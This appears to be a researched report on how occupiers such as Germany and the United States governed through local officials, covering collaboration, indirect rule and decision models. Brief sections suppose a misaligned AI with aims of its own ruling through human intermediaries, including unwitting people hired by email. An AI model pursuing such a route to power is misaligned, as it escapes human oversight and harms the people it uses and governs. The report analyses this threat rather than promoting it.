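# Collaboration and indirect rule: how occupiers govern through existing officials, and whether an AI could do the same

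## What occupation, indirect rule and collaboration mean

An occupation begins when a foreign power takes control of a territory and its people without their prior consent. The occupier must then collect taxes, ration food, run the railways and police the streets, but few occupiers can send enough of their own people to do this. In the 1940s, several found that a few thousand foreign officials could govern tens of millions of people if the existing ministries, town halls and police stations kept working. The staff of those offices speak the language and know the files, and the population is used to obeying them. Historians have long studied how occupiers obtained this help, why people gave it and what each side gave up. This history is also relevant to the newer question of whether an artificial intelligence (AI) with aims of its own could work through people in a similar way.

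### Direct and indirect rule

Under direct rule, the occupier's own staff hold the government posts and give orders to the population. Under indirect rule, local authorities stay in office and the occupier supervises them. An intermediary is a local person or body through which the occupier rules the population. It can be a single police chief, a ministry or a whole government.

Direct and indirect rule are the ends of a scale, and American plans for Japan moved a long way towards indirect rule in the summer of 1945. According to the National Diet Library's *U.S. Initial Post-Surrender Policy for Japan*, the basic policy paper still provided for a direct military administration in June. A revision of 11 August introduced indirect control, and the War Department made it the stated policy later that month. President Truman approved the final text on 6 September, and it is reprinted in the State-War-Navy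 Coordinating Committee's *Politico-Military Problems in the Far East* (1945). The choice was made partly because the United States wanted to reach its goals "with a minimum commitment of its forces and resources". The Supreme Commander would therefore exercise his authority through the Japanese government, including the emperor, but only as far as this served American objectives. He could still change the machinery of government, replace personnel or act directly if the Japanese authorities fell short. The policy was "to use the existing form of Government in Japan, not to support it". Japanese newspapers printed it on 24 September, so officials could read there that direct rule remained possible.

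Germany ruled occupied Europe both directly and through local governments. The London Review of Books' review of *Hitler's Empire*, Mark Mazower's study of Nazi rule, describes a great variety of arrangements, from collaborating regimes such as Slovakia and Vichy France to outright military government. In Denmark the king, the cabinet and the civil service stayed in place. In Poland, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *German Rule in Occupied Europe*, the Germans killed or imprisoned many teachers, priests and cultural figures. These people made up much of the class that an occupier might otherwise have used as intermediaries.

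The scale measures who holds office, which is a poor guide to who decides. In 1944 French officials still held their posts, but their government had little say. *Collaboration in wartime France, 1940–1944* (Lemmes, 2008) describes a regime that had real room for manoeuvre at first, but lost it until it mostly carried out German demands. The regime often preferred to do the dirty work itself to keep up at least the illusion of sovereignty. *The Banality of Judgment*, by the political scientist Ethan Hollander, treats such relationships as a negotiated trade in which local leaders comply on some matters in return for autonomy and assistance on others. Formal theories of indirect rule start from that trade.

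### State collaboration, collaborationism and accommodation

In this report, collaboration means working with or for an occupier, whatever the motive. The standard distinction, between state collaboration and collaborationism, comes from a 1968 article by Stanley Hoffmann, a Harvard scholar who had hidden from the Nazis in southern France as a child.

State collaboration is cooperation that a government or civil service adopts as policy, for reasons of state. The usual example is Marshal Philippe Pétain's government at Vichy, which expected Germany to win the war and offered political and economic cooperation in the hope of a favourable place in postwar Europe. Collaborationism is collaboration out of sympathy with the occupier's cause. One example is Marcel Déat's Rassemblement national populaire, a party that flourished in occupied Paris on German money. Déat and others like him attacked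 Vichy for bargaining with the Germans instead of joining them wholeheartedly. By Lemmes's figures, the collaborationist groups had perhaps 150,000 members at their peak in 1942, and most of the population mistrusted them or was hostile to them.

The line between the two is not sharp, as Hoffmann acknowledged. He wrote that there were "almost as many collaborationisms as there were proponents or practitioners of collaboration", in a passage reprinted in the History News Network's *How History Will Judge the Complicit*. Vichy had its own ideological programme, an authoritarian "national revolution" that the defeat gave it the chance to carry out, and members of the Paris parties had careers to make. The encyclopedia EHNE calls the boundaries porous and adds that many of the most extreme collaborators thought of themselves as patriots. Patriotism does not reliably predict resistance. In *Nationalism,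 Collaboration, and Resistance*, Kocher, Lawrence and Monteiro argue from the French case that a nationalist population may choose acquiescence or active collaboration.

Lemmes writes that Hitler generally preferred traditional elites to local fascists because large parts of society supported the elites. The obedience they already commanded was more useful to him than agreement with his views. An intermediary therefore need not share the occupier's aims, and an open enthusiast may be a poor choice.

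Most people in an occupied country fit neither of Hoffmann's categories. The Swiss historian Philippe Burrin calls their behaviour accommodation, by which he means adjusting to an occupier in order to go on living and working, without supporting its aims. Accommodation is the main subject of his *France under the Germans* (1996), and Publishers Weekly's review notes that he found it sometimes profitable as well as expedient. Lemmes, who studied French business and the construction industry in particular, found that companies eager to serve the German cause were as rare as companies that properly resisted it. The great majority adapted, in very different ways.

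Accommodation and collaboration overlap. A baker who sells bread to whoever comes in is only accommodating. A prefecture clerk who processes German requisitions because he needs his salary is accommodating in his motives, but his work is collaboration, and indirect rule depends on many clerks like him.

### A description and an accusation

Not every historian would call that clerk a collaborator. Lemmes reserves "collaboration" for cooperation that people at least partly chose, beyond what survival required, and some scholars would drop the word because of its moral charge. Digeser (2021) traces the origin of that charge in *Collaboration and Its Political Functions*. Before the war, French and English speakers mostly used the word for joint work in literature, science or administration, although Italian socialists had already used it against comrades who were willing to work with the Liberals.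 The Franco-German armistice of June 1940 used it in a neutral administrative sense, requiring French officials to follow German decisions and "collaborate faithfully with them" (translation from *Collaboration in the History of Wartime East Asia*, 2013). On 30 October, six days after meeting Hitler, Pétain announced on the radio that the two countries would collaborate, and the same article dates the word's bad reputation from that broadcast. Digeser thinks the change was slower. Charles de Gaulle, the leader of the Free French in London, was putting the word in scare quotes by December 1940, but clear uses of it as an accusation appear in the press only from 1943.

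"Collaboration" therefore has a favourable sense, a hostile one and a more or less neutral one. Using the word in its hostile sense, like using "massacre", means passing judgement, because the speaker has to decide whether the occupation was unjust and whether the act helped it. The word is also vague. Digeser lists borderline cases, including saluting, hanging out a flag, reporting a crime and negotiating for more rations. Occupiers could exploit this vagueness, because a person who has decided that one small step is not collaboration will find it easy to say the same of the next.

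The philosophers Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, whose account Digeser discusses, have tried to define collaboration more precisely. They hold that collaborators accept somebody else's plan and adjust their own actions to it. By that test, the bureaucrats who kept the water and electricity running in Paris under German orders would probably be collaborators, but most of the women punished by their neighbours after the liberation for relationships with German soldiers would not.

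The neutral sense of "collaboration" is the useful one for comparing occupations. It covers both a French prefect who worked under the Germans and a Japanese minister who worked under the Americans, and it implies nothing about whether they did equal wrong. Digeser warns that readers will tend to hear the hostile sense anyway, which is a reason to call the person an intermediary and use "collaboration" only for the relationship.

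### Article 43 and the lawful reason to stay

An official who stayed at work in 1940 could point to international law. The Hague Convention on land warfare came into force in January 1910 (*Laws and Customs of War on Land*, 1907), and Article 43 of its annexed regulations applies once authority has in fact passed to the occupier. Dinstein (2004), in *Legislation Under Article 43 of the Hague Regulations*, finds two separate duties in the article: the occupier must restore and ensure public order and life as far as possible, and it must respect the laws in force "unless absolutely prevented". The common English version has "safety" instead of "life", but only the French text is binding (Dinstein, 2011, *The maintenance of law and order in occupied territories*). "Public life" includes schools, markets and hospitals as well as policing. Sassòli (2004), in *Article 43 of the Hague Regulations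 and Peace Operations*, reads the first duty as an aim that the occupier must pursue by all lawful and proportionate means, not a result that it must guarantee. Scholars also commonly read the article as generally barring occupiers from remaking a country's administrative structure, although *Preoccupied with occupation* shows that many occupiers and jurists have looked for exceptions.

The article rests on the idea of stewardship, in which the defeated government remains sovereign while the occupier temporarily exercises its functions. Roshwald's *Initial Choices and Conditions* explains that, on this view, it made perfect sense for civil servants, mayors, judges and police officers to stay at their posts even while their government fought on from exile. The Dutch government had reached that conclusion before the war and written it into instructions for its officials.

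Article 43 binds the occupier, however, and does not oblige any official to serve. It also gives officials no guidance on orders unrelated to public order. Its drafters assumed that an army's needs could be kept separate from a population's daily life. Roshwald, following the legal scholar Eyal Benvenisti, doubts that this was ever true and calls the scheme "aspirational at best" in an age of total war. A railway that brings food to a city can also carry troops and deportees, and the stationmaster does the same work in each case.

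### The three main cases

Germany invaded Denmark and Norway in April 1940 and the Netherlands and Belgium in May, and held most of this territory until 1944 or 1945. Hirschfeld, in *Hitler's War Aims*, cites a classification in which Germany took these four countries for military and strategic reasons, as a means to larger goals elsewhere. The countries kept different degrees of native authority. Denmark kept its king and cabinet. The Dutch queen and ministers escaped to London, while the secretaries-general, the senior civil servants of each ministry, stayed and ran the administration under German supervision. The Norwegian and Belgian governments also went into exile. Norway's civil administration mostly kept functioning, as Statistics Norway's *Jewish persecution during World War II* notes in asking whether its work had helped the occupier.

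France signed an armistice on 22 June 1940. German forces occupied three-fifths of the country, including Paris and the Atlantic coast, and left the rest unoccupied until November 1942. A French government under Pétain was based at Vichy, in the unoccupied zone. In principle it also had authority in the occupied zone, where it needed the German military commander's approval. Unlike the Dutch secretaries-general, it was a full government with its own policies. On 10 July the National Assembly voted 569 to 80 to let Pétain draft a new constitution, and he used the vote to replace the republic.

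Japan surrendered in August 1945 and remained under Allied, in practice American, occupation until 1952. General Douglas MacArthur was Supreme Commander for the Allied Powers, or SCAP, a name also used for his headquarters. The emperor, the cabinet and the ministries stayed in place under him. SCAP aimed to disarm Japan and introduce democratic reforms, whereas Germany had wanted quiet and economic plunder in the countries it occupied, so the case helps to separate the general features of indirect rule from those specific to the Nazis. The occupation is also hard to reconcile with Article 43, since American policy called for repealing whole classes of Japanese law.

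### Why the question arises for AI

A misaligned AI pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Such a system might be very capable and still lack much of what governing requires. It might have no bodies to guard buildings or repair power lines. It would have no legal authority to sign decrees or command police, and few people would feel bound to obey it because it would lack legitimacy. People could supply all of these. Germany obtained something similar from Vichy, whose assets, according to Lemmes, included its authority over the French administration and Pétain's popularity.

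The comparison is imperfect. Germany and the United States arrived with armies and could rule directly if their intermediaries refused, but an AI without bodies could not. The Dutch secretaries-general also knew whose orders they were carrying out, while a person who takes instructions by email from an unknown client may not. That person could become an unwitting intermediary, someone who carries out an AI's plans without knowing that an AI made them or what they are for.

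### What each kind of evidence can show

Formal theory can identify when an occupier would do better with intermediaries than without them, provided that its assumptions hold. Historians need archives to find out whether real officials reasoned that way. Burrin used business and bank records, police files, and reports on opened mail and telephone conversations. Historians can establish from such papers who gave an order, who carried it out and how many people the occupier employed. Motives are harder to recover because officials under supervision wrote with their supervisors in mind, as many did with a court after the war.

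Historians also cannot learn from one country's archive what would have happened if its officials had refused. Franck (1942) judged that the policy could hardly have worked if the most senior French civil servants had not quietly gone along with it. That is plausible, but testing it requires cases where the native administration was missing. Korea, Germany and Iraq are useful because occupiers there removed officials or kept the wrong ones, though these countries also differed from Japan in many other ways. The line that divided France in 1940 allows a closer comparison, between neighbouring districts under different authorities, but only if local politics did not affect where the line ran, which scholars dispute.

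Intelligence files and trial records give individuals' age, occupation and party, but they cover only people whom somebody noticed or chose to prosecute. Laboratory experiments can isolate a cause because experimenters randomly assign who receives which instruction and from whom, but a session lasts about an hour and participants then go home. The only direct evidence about machines in this role comes from observing AI systems that already hire or direct people. It shows whether people will take the work and on what terms, but so far it comes mostly from systems whose owners had assigned them the task.

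## Theories of the bargain between occupier and intermediary

The fullest manual for ruling through local authorities comes from colonial Africa. Colonial powers were occupiers in the sense used here, and they stayed long enough to turn improvised arrangements into doctrine. Later historians and political scientists asked why the arrangement worked and when a ruler would choose it. Economists provided a way to analyze its main weakness, which is that intermediaries may not want what the occupier wants.

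### Lugard's doctrine

Frederick Lugard, a British soldier and administrator, developed his system of indirect rule in Northern Nigeria in the early 1900s. His *The Dual Mandate in British Tropical Africa* (1926; first published in 1922) describes the chiefs as "an integral part of the machinery of the administration". An emir, or Muslim ruler, had his own headmen, courts, treasury and unarmed police. A British official called a Resident advised the emir, who had to follow this advice on general policy but issued the orders as his own. When a British District Officer travelled through the emirate, the emir's messenger usually went with him and spoke for him. Lugard told Residents not to interfere in ways that lowered a chief's prestige, because the British depended on that prestige.

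Taxation worked the same way. Village and district headmen assessed and collected a single tax under British supervision. In what Lugard called the advanced communities, half of it went to the emir's treasury, which paid the emir and his staff, and the rest went to the colonial government. The tax looked to taxpayers like one imposed by their own ruler, and the ruler did not look like a British employee.

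The British kept six powers for themselves. Only they could raise armed forces, impose taxes, make laws (chiefs could make local rules if the Governor approved them), take land for public or commercial use, control foreigners, and confirm or depose a chief. A chief therefore had no army to rebel with and no independent income. Lugard also expected chiefs to report trouble early out of self-interest, because they would soon see that an uprising against the British would overthrow them too. He was writing about Fulani emirs whom the British had defeated a generation before. He justified the system by claiming that Africans could not yet govern themselves, and he did not regard the reserved powers as temporary.

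The system also needed supervisors whom the chiefs could believe. In *State-Building Lessons from the British Empire* (2019), the economist Roger Myerson describes how Britain provided them. An average district had about 50,000 inhabitants and one District Officer, who spent at least a couple of months a year touring it. A provincial commissioner supervised three or four District Officers. The officers changed districts every few years, so people with a complaint about one could take it to his successor. Each officer also left written notes of any promise he had made to a local leader. Without them, a chief would have had to assume that a promise lasted only as long as the officer's posting.

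Lugard's doctrine assumes that there is a chief whom people already obey. Igboland, in south-eastern Nigeria, often had no such chief, so the British appointed "warrant chiefs". The encyclopedia entry *Dual Mandate, Africa* says these men lacked legitimacy and were deeply resented, and it calls indirect rule there a total failure. Lugard himself had warned against copying a model into places with different traditions, but Myerson notes that he still looked for individuals in the east who could serve as autocratic chiefs.

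Successful chiefs posed a different problem, because British recognition was enough to keep them in office even if they neglected their people. Before colonial rule, a chief who lost his people's support risked a violent challenge. Myerson draws here on two critics of the system, Margery Perham and Mahmood Mamdani, and adds that District Officers could find the result convenient, since they became the only people to whom anyone could complain. In the long run, however, the chiefs lost the popular support for which the British had recruited them, and a chief whom people obey only out of fear of the British adds little to what the British could do alone.

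### Robinson and the supply of collaborators

In his 1972 essay *Non-European Foundations of European Imperialism*, the historian Ronald Robinson asked how a handful of European officials had controlled large societies in Africa and Asia, and how small nationalist elites later persuaded them to leave. He answered both questions with a general theory of collaboration. As Bührer, Eichmann and colleagues summarise it in *Cooperation and Empire*, he claimed that local people who worked with the colonial state helped to create empires, then to preserve them and finally to dissolve them.

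The mechanism consists of two linked bargains. In one, the European official offers a local elite benefits such as trade, arms, office or protection in return for revenue and order. In the other, that elite has to keep its own followers content. If the official demands too much, the elite cannot satisfy its followers, loses their support and can no longer provide revenue and order. An occupier must therefore leave its intermediaries enough to govern with. In Robinson's account, colonial rule ended when nationalist movements had won over or displaced the intermediaries and the colonial power could find no adequate replacements.

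This description is persuasive but hard to test. After an empire has ended, one can always say that it had run out of collaborators. A prediction would have to state in advance how many were needed and of what kind. Bührer and colleagues concede that the thesis may have been something of a truism, although most earlier historians had ignored the point. They also find Robinson too concerned with elites, and they extend the inquiry to clerks, soldiers, interpreters and teachers. Collins, in *Britain, France and the Decolonization of Africa*, objects that Robinson and his co-author Jack Gallagher still left the final decision to politicians in Europe. The theory also does not explain how German rule in Western Europe ended, because Allied armies drove Germany out even though it still had many French, Dutch and Belgian officials at work in 1944.

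Robinson's word "bargain" can make the relationship sound gentler than it was. Bührer and colleagues point out that when cooperation failed, the colonial state usually tried to enforce it with violence. *Civilized Barbarism*, a study of 193 colonial wars between 1816 and 2003, finds that colonial powers were more likely to harm civilians where they relied on settlers or local intermediaries to make up for their weakness. This counts against the idea that indirect rule is the mild option, though it does not prove that using intermediaries caused the violence, because a state's weakness may lead it both to seek local help and to resort to terror.

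### When a ruler chooses indirect rule

John Gerring and three co-authors proposed a more testable theory in *An Institutional Theory of Direct and Indirect Rule* (2011). They argue that a dominant power is more likely to rule indirectly where the subordinate territory already has a well-organised state. If tax rolls, courts and a chain of command exist, the ruler can give orders to senior officials and expect their subordinates to act on them. Otherwise, the ruler must build these institutions or send its own people.

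Britain and France colonised similar societies in Africa but ruled them differently, so existing institutions alone cannot explain how an empire ruled. Müller-Crepon (2020), in *Continuity or Change?*, finds that the British ruled more indirectly, while the French had a centralised blueprint, a republican ideology that aimed to transform societies, and more administrators. By his estimate, reported in Letsa and Wilfahrt's *The Mechanisms of Direct and Indirect Rule* (2020), the French dismantled seven in ten of the precolonial states and chiefdoms they took over in sub-Saharan Africa, and the British three in ten. In former British colonies, traditional institutions today tend to be stronger where precolonial states were more centralised, but the African Economic History Network's *Continuity or Change?* shows no such pattern in former French colonies. Existing institutions seem to have mattered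 more where the coloniser was willing to use them. Letsa and Wilfahrt caution, however, that the French also relied heavily on local intermediaries in many regions, so the two empires differed less in practice than in doctrine.

Occupied Poland is a harder case for the theory. In 1939 it had ministries, courts and a trained civil service, so on Gerring's argument it was a good candidate for indirect rule. Germany instead set out to destroy its educated class. An existing state makes indirect rule possible, but the occupier must also want the population to go on living as an organised society, and the theory explains little about occupiers who do not want this.

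The choice can also change over time. *On the Origins of Direct Rule*, a study of armed groups and customary chiefs in eastern Congo, finds more indirect rule where the chief has more power over villagers relative to the group. At first the chief collects taxes for the group and helps make it legitimate. Later the group collects taxes and administers justice itself. On this view, rulers who lack knowledge or legitimacy use indirect rule until they have acquired enough of both. Garfias and Sellars (2017) trace a similar move to direct rule in Mexico in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. The Spanish crown had first relied on *encomienda* holders, who received the right to extract taxes and labour from the local population. These holders were not native officials, but they too made themselves easier to replace by teaching the ruler how to govern.

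### Werner Best's ranking

German officials produced a theory of their own during the war. Werner Best, an SS lawyer, ran the administrative staff of the German military commander in Paris from 1940 to 1942. In 1941 he published a ranking of the ways in which Germany could administer other countries, from the lightest to the heaviest:

- In an alliance administration, Germany dealt with an intact government largely through diplomats, as in Denmark.
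- In a supervisory administration (*Aufsichtsverwaltung*), a small German staff oversaw an existing bureaucracy, as in France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Norway.
- In a governing administration, Germans took the main decisions themselves and kept a native administration beneath them, as in the Protectorate of Bohemia and Moravia.
- In a colonial administration, Germans ruled a population that they considered unfit to run its own affairs, as in occupied Poland.

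In *Die Besatzungssysteme der Achsenmächte*, the Polish historian Czesław Madajczyk attributes the last three of these types to Nazi theorists in general. He found that the lighter forms appealed to German planners because they required fewer staff. According to Madajczyk, Hitler and his circle often cited British experience, even when planning the occupation of the East. They considered the French colonial system and Germany's own before 1914 too elaborate and expensive, and the British example also suited their racism. But they could not easily apply it in the East because partisan movements grew too quickly there.

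Best's ranking mixes how many Germans were needed to run a country with how highly the Nazis rated its people. Poland received the heaviest form of rule because the Nazis rated Poles low, not because Polish clerks were incompetent. The ranking is therefore good evidence of what German planners intended, but it does not show which form of administration works best.

It also leaves out what the occupier offers in return. In early 1943 Italian officials proposed a declaration that would give the occupied peoples some hope for their future, so that they would cooperate more closely. Hitler rejected it. Madajczyk reports that Steengracht, of the German Foreign Office, wanted Germany to remain free to impose levies and thought such a statement would look weak. That summer some German officers admired how Japan had recruited collaborators in Asia, but Hitler told his generals that concessions could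 never secure lasting loyalty from a defeated people. Lugard's officers had written down their promises so that their successors would keep them, whereas Hitler preferred to make none. Officials in occupied countries therefore had to guess what they would get for their service.

### The principal-agent problem

In economics, a principal is someone who wants a job done, and an agent is the person who does it for them. A principal-agent problem arises when the two want different things and the principal cannot see everything the agent does. The problem is severe for an occupier that relies on local officials, because many of those officials would like the occupier to leave.

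Part of the problem is hidden action, meaning that the occupier can see results but not effort. If a district delivers less grain than ordered, the harvest may have been poor, a lorry may have broken down, or a clerk may have deliberately lost the forms. Punishing every shortfall hurts unlucky officials along with disloyal ones and frightens off good staff, but accepting every excuse encourages officials to make more of them.

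Another part is hidden loyalty, which matters before an official starts work. Officials know their own sympathies, but the occupier does not. A person who plans to sabotage the administration has good reason to seem enthusiastic, and enthusiasm is easy to fake. Lugard had his emirs swear on the Koran to harbour no treachery, but an oath deters only people who take oaths seriously. A long record of support for the occupier is harder to fake, but the people who have one are often those whom their neighbours trust least.

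The following example uses invented figures. An occupier takes over a country with 300,000 native officials and assigns one supervisor to every 200 of them. It needs 1,500 supervisors, whereas replacing the officials would take 300,000 of its own people. But a supervisor who spends 2,000 hours a year only checking on officials can give each of them just ten hours a year. Suppose that with so little supervision the officials withhold a fifth of their work, and that each doubling of the number of supervisors halves this loss.

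| Supervisors | Officials per supervisor | Officials' work lost each year (in person-years) | Person-years saved per added supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 200 | 60,000 | – |
| 3,000 | 100 | 30,000 | 20 |
| 6,000 | 50 | 15,000 | 5 |
| 12,000 | 25 | 7,500 | 1.25 |

If the occupier values one of its own trained people as highly as ten local officials, it should stop at 3,000 supervisors and accept the loss of 30,000 person-years, because additional supervisors would be worth more to it than the work they recovered. A sensible occupier therefore tolerates some shirking, though the right amount of supervision would change if it required far fewer trained people, for instance because an AI did the checking.

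Shirking can do the occupier more harm if officials concentrate it on the occupier's own demands, such as requisitions and labour drafts. With 3,000 supervisors, officials withhold a tenth of their work. If they spread this evenly, the occupier may hardly notice. But suppose the occupier's demands make up a fifth of all the work. If officials directed all their shirking at these demands and did everything else properly, half of what the occupier came for would go undone.

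The occupier can try to reduce shirking by choosing different people, but it often has to choose between a competent official who is lukewarm about the occupation and a loyal one who is bad at the job. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the competent official completes 90 per cent of ordinary tasks but only 30 per cent of the orders he detests, while the loyal one completes 50 per cent of everything. If the competent official detests a tenth of the orders, he completes 84 per cent of the work and is the better choice. The loyal official becomes the better choice only when the competent one detests more than two-thirds of the orders. This fits Hitler's preference for traditional elites over local fascists, and it suggests that an occupier will turn to loyal officials as its demands grow harsher.

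In *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin argue that an able subordinate is more likely to betray a ruler because he is better at judging when a plot would succeed. In an occupation, a capable prefect may realize before his supervisors do that the war is turning against them.

Principal-agent theory usually predicts that agents will do less than they are told, and it has more difficulty explaining officials who do more. Vichy, for example, was ready to do the dirty work itself. Its aims differed from Germany's, but the difference led it to do extra work on Germany's behalf rather than shirk.

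### Why officials serve

Historians and political scientists have proposed many reasons why people serve an occupier, and each of the six main ones is closely associated with a particular author.

Pay and career are the most obvious inducements for intermediaries. Benjamin Lawrance, Emily Osborn and Richard Roberts collected much of the evidence for colonial Africa in *Intermediaries, Interpreters, and Clerks* (2006), and an American Historical Association panel later discussed these low-level employees in light of Robinson's "bargain of collaboration". Clerks make the same kind of bargain as emirs, on a smaller scale.

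The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas, the main author on fear as a motive for cooperation, argues in *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006) that people tend to cooperate with whichever side controls their area and can single them out for punishment, whatever their private sympathies. On this view, sympathy for a side often follows its control of an area instead of causing it.

Officials most often cite duty to the public as their motive. Roshwald sets out the legal reasoning behind this claim. A stronger version, the shield argument, is that the official protects the population from something worse by staying in office.

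Stanley Hoffmann used the term "collaborationism" for collaboration motivated by ideology. Ideology explains well why members of the Paris parties worked with the occupier, but few of the clerks did so for that reason.

Some people care little about the occupier but cooperate to get help against a domestic rival. The sociologist Jan Gross showed in *Revolution from Abroad* (1988) how residents of eastern Poland used the Soviet authorities to settle scores with their neighbours after 1939. Rulers do this too. In Hyderabad, the Indian state that Bührer studies, the ruler, known as the Nizam, cooperated with the British from the late eighteenth century on condition that they provided troops he could use against his Indian enemies.

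Finally, people may serve because they believe the occupier will win. In *Vichy France* (1972), Robert Paxton used this belief to explain Pétain's offers to Germany and made it central to the study of wartime France.

People do not always fit neatly under one of these motives. Ghulam Husain Khan came from a family that had served India's Mughal rulers, and in the 1770s he offered his services to the British. Yet he also wrote that the corruption of East India Company officials was draining Bengal of its wealth, and he believed that the British would never understand Indian customs. Bührer and colleagues call such men "uneasy collaborators", a term they borrow from the historian Christopher Bayly. A theory of the bargain needs some way to weigh the career interests that drew Khan to the British against his judgement of their rule.

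### A decision with numbers

A simple calculation can do this, again with invented figures. An official will receive pay worth 10 if he serves. If he refuses, he will lose his home and might go to prison, which he counts as a loss of 15. He would be ashamed of the work, which he counts as a loss of 5. If the occupier loses the war, the next government will punish him for having served, which he counts as a loss of 60.

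If he serves, he gains 10, loses 5, and loses a further 60 multiplied by the chance that the occupier is defeated. If he refuses, he loses 15 for certain. Serving is better as long as

10 − 5 − (60 × chance of defeat) > −15,

which means that 60 times the chance of defeat must be less than 20. He serves while he believes that the chance of the occupier's defeat is below one third.

Each side can change his mind by changing a term in the same sum. If the occupier doubles his pay to 20, he will serve until the chance of defeat reaches one half. If instead he faces no penalty for refusing, he will leave once the chance passes one in twelve, so the threat matters more than the salary in keeping him at his desk. A government in exile that convincingly promises to double the later punishment lowers the threshold to one in six. If his moral cost is above 25, he will refuse even if he is certain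 that the occupier will win. This case covers people who resisted in 1940, when a German victory looked very likely.

### How expectations tip a whole service

An official's choice also depends on what he expects his colleagues to do. If many officials leave, the occupier grows weaker and is more likely to be defeated, which gives the remaining officials a reason to leave too. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described this kind of process in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He showed that two groups with almost identical preferences can behave very differently because in one of them a few early movers set off the rest.

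An extension of the invented example shows this. Suppose the officials' moral costs are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and everything else stays the same. The most reluctant official then leaves when the chance of defeat passes 25 per cent, and the least reluctant when it passes about 42 per cent. Suppose also that each tenth of the service that leaves adds 2.5 percentage points to the chance of defeat.

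At a 24 per cent chance of defeat, no officials leave. If bad news from the front raises the chance to 26 per cent, 6 per cent of them leave, which raises it to 27.5 per cent. At that level a total of 15 per cent want to leave, and their departure raises it to nearly 30 per cent. After a few more rounds every official has left, although the news itself raised the chance of defeat by only two percentage points. If the departure of each tenth of the officials added one point instead of 2.5, the process would stop once 15 per cent had left.

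The later punishment can have the opposite effect, because no government can punish everybody. Suppose the next government can punish 30,000 officials. If only 30,000 have served, each can expect the full penalty of 60. If all 300,000 have served and the government picks its targets at random, each has a one-in-ten chance of punishment, and the expected penalty falls to 6. That is too little to make anyone leave, even if the occupier is certain to lose. An official may therefore do whatever he expects the others to do. This makes the first weeks of an occupation important. When a king or minister publicly tells officials to stay at work, each can infer that his colleagues will probably stay.

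Such models explain why obedience can seem solid for years and then collapse quickly. They are less useful for predicting when it will collapse, because that depends on officials' thresholds, which nobody can observe and the officials have reason to hide.

### Officials who served at a loss

The calculation is worst at explaining why officials stayed when it favoured leaving. By the summer of 1944, an official in occupied Europe might reasonably have put the chance of German defeat at 90 per cent. His expected punishment would then have been 54, far more than the 20 in favour of serving, but many officials stayed in their posts until the Allies arrived.

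One explanation keeps the model but corrects how it was applied. An official who has already served for four years cannot undo them by resigning. If 50 of the 60 points of punishment are for what he has already done, staying on puts only another 10 at risk. At a 90 per cent chance of defeat, that is an expected loss of 9, so under the model he should stay. If this explanation is right, new recruits should be hard to find late in an occupation while long-serving officials stay on, which historians can check.

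Some officials may instead have stayed out of duty. An official who believes that a fanatic would replace him may think it worse to leave than to stay, and may accept punishment for staying. Some officials surely reasoned this way. But a strong enough sense of duty could explain any decision, and accused officials had an obvious interest in claiming it afterwards. The explanation needs evidence that the official acted on this duty at the time and at some risk, such as by warning people before an arrest or deliberately losing a file that the police wanted. Records of who collaborated can help to test the other motives, but they rarely contain this kind of evidence, because an official who wanted to keep his post had to hide it.

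Many officials may never have made a decision of this sort. The model assumes that a person compares two options, but the clerk in an occupied town hall simply came to work on Monday as he had the week before, and only leaving would have required a decision. The occupier's demands then grew in small steps that seldom forced him to choose. If this describes most officials, an occupier gains more by leaving their routine undisturbed than by raising their pay, and resignations should cluster around sudden, visible demands, such as a compulsory oath, more than around news of the war.

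## Administrative records from the Netherlands, Belgium, Denmark and Norway

Germany invaded all four countries in the spring of 1940. Each had a well-run civil service, but by the autumn they were being governed quite differently. Denmark had kept its cabinet, while senior officials ran the Dutch and Belgian ministries. In Norway the German commissioner had given most of the ministries to local Nazis. Because all four administrations faced the same occupier at the same time, historians have a fair chance of learning from their files how much these differences mattered and what officials did when German demands went beyond keeping order.

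### Supervisors and police

Gert Jan van Setten, whose doctoral research is reported in NL Times' *Dutch officials cooperated closely with German occupiers during WWII* (2023), found that each Dutch ministry had several dozen German supervisors, and that officials could do nothing without a supervisor's initials. With about ten ministries, this comes to a few hundred Germans in central government for a country of nine million people, not counting those posted to the provinces. A Nuremberg prosecutor explained, in a transcript published by Harvard Law School, that Germany set up no formal occupation authority in Denmark, so it probably needed even fewer people there.

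The supervisors in The Hague were mostly well-qualified specialists. According to Van Setten, they respected their Dutch colleagues and wanted to keep their posts, especially once the bombing of Germany grew heavier. Together the two groups kept out pushy and incompetent members of the NSB, the Dutch Nazi party. An occupier therefore has a principal-agent problem with its own supervisors too, because a supervisor who enjoys a quiet posting has little reason to report problems.

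The counts below compare police numbers between countries in about 1942. They cover only German police, not administrators or ordinary troops. The historians Pim Griffioen and Ron Zeller give them in *General Introduction Part II*, part of an online course by the European Holocaust Research Infrastructure (EHRI). In Belgium most of these men were military police under the army's administration. The populations are rounded.

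| Country | Population | German police | Inhabitants per German policeman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 9 million | 4,700 | 1,900 |
| Belgium | 8 million | 1,800 | 4,400 |
| France | 40 million | 7,400 | 5,400 |

Even in the Netherlands, where they had nearly three times as many police per inhabitant as in France, the Germans had too few to police the country without Dutch help. The difference in police per inhabitant mattered later, when the Germans began to deport Jews.

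### The Dutch instructions of 1937

The Dutch had planned for an occupation. In 1937 the government of Hendrikus Colijn, which had seen Belgium occupied in the First World War, drew up instructions (*Aanwijzingen*) for its officials. The head of state and the cabinet would continue the war from abroad. The civil service would stay in place under the secretaries-general and keep the administration working as well as possible "in the interests of the population", a phrase italicized in the original. *Initial Choices and Conditions* explains that this phrase made service conditional but left officials to judge when their presence was doing more harm than good.

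Queen Wilhelmina and her cabinet left the Netherlands on 13 May 1940. By 16 May the secretaries-general had told the German army's administrators they were willing to cooperate. Four days later, in a radio broadcast from London, Prime Minister Dirk Jan de Geer told officials and mayors to stay at their posts and work with the occupier in the national interest, according to Kennis van de Overheid (2020). De Geer wanted to negotiate with Germany. The queen accepted his resignation in August, and when he slipped back into occupied Europe the following February, the government in exile denounced him as disloyal. Officials who had followed his instructions received no equally clear statement of when to stop cooperating.

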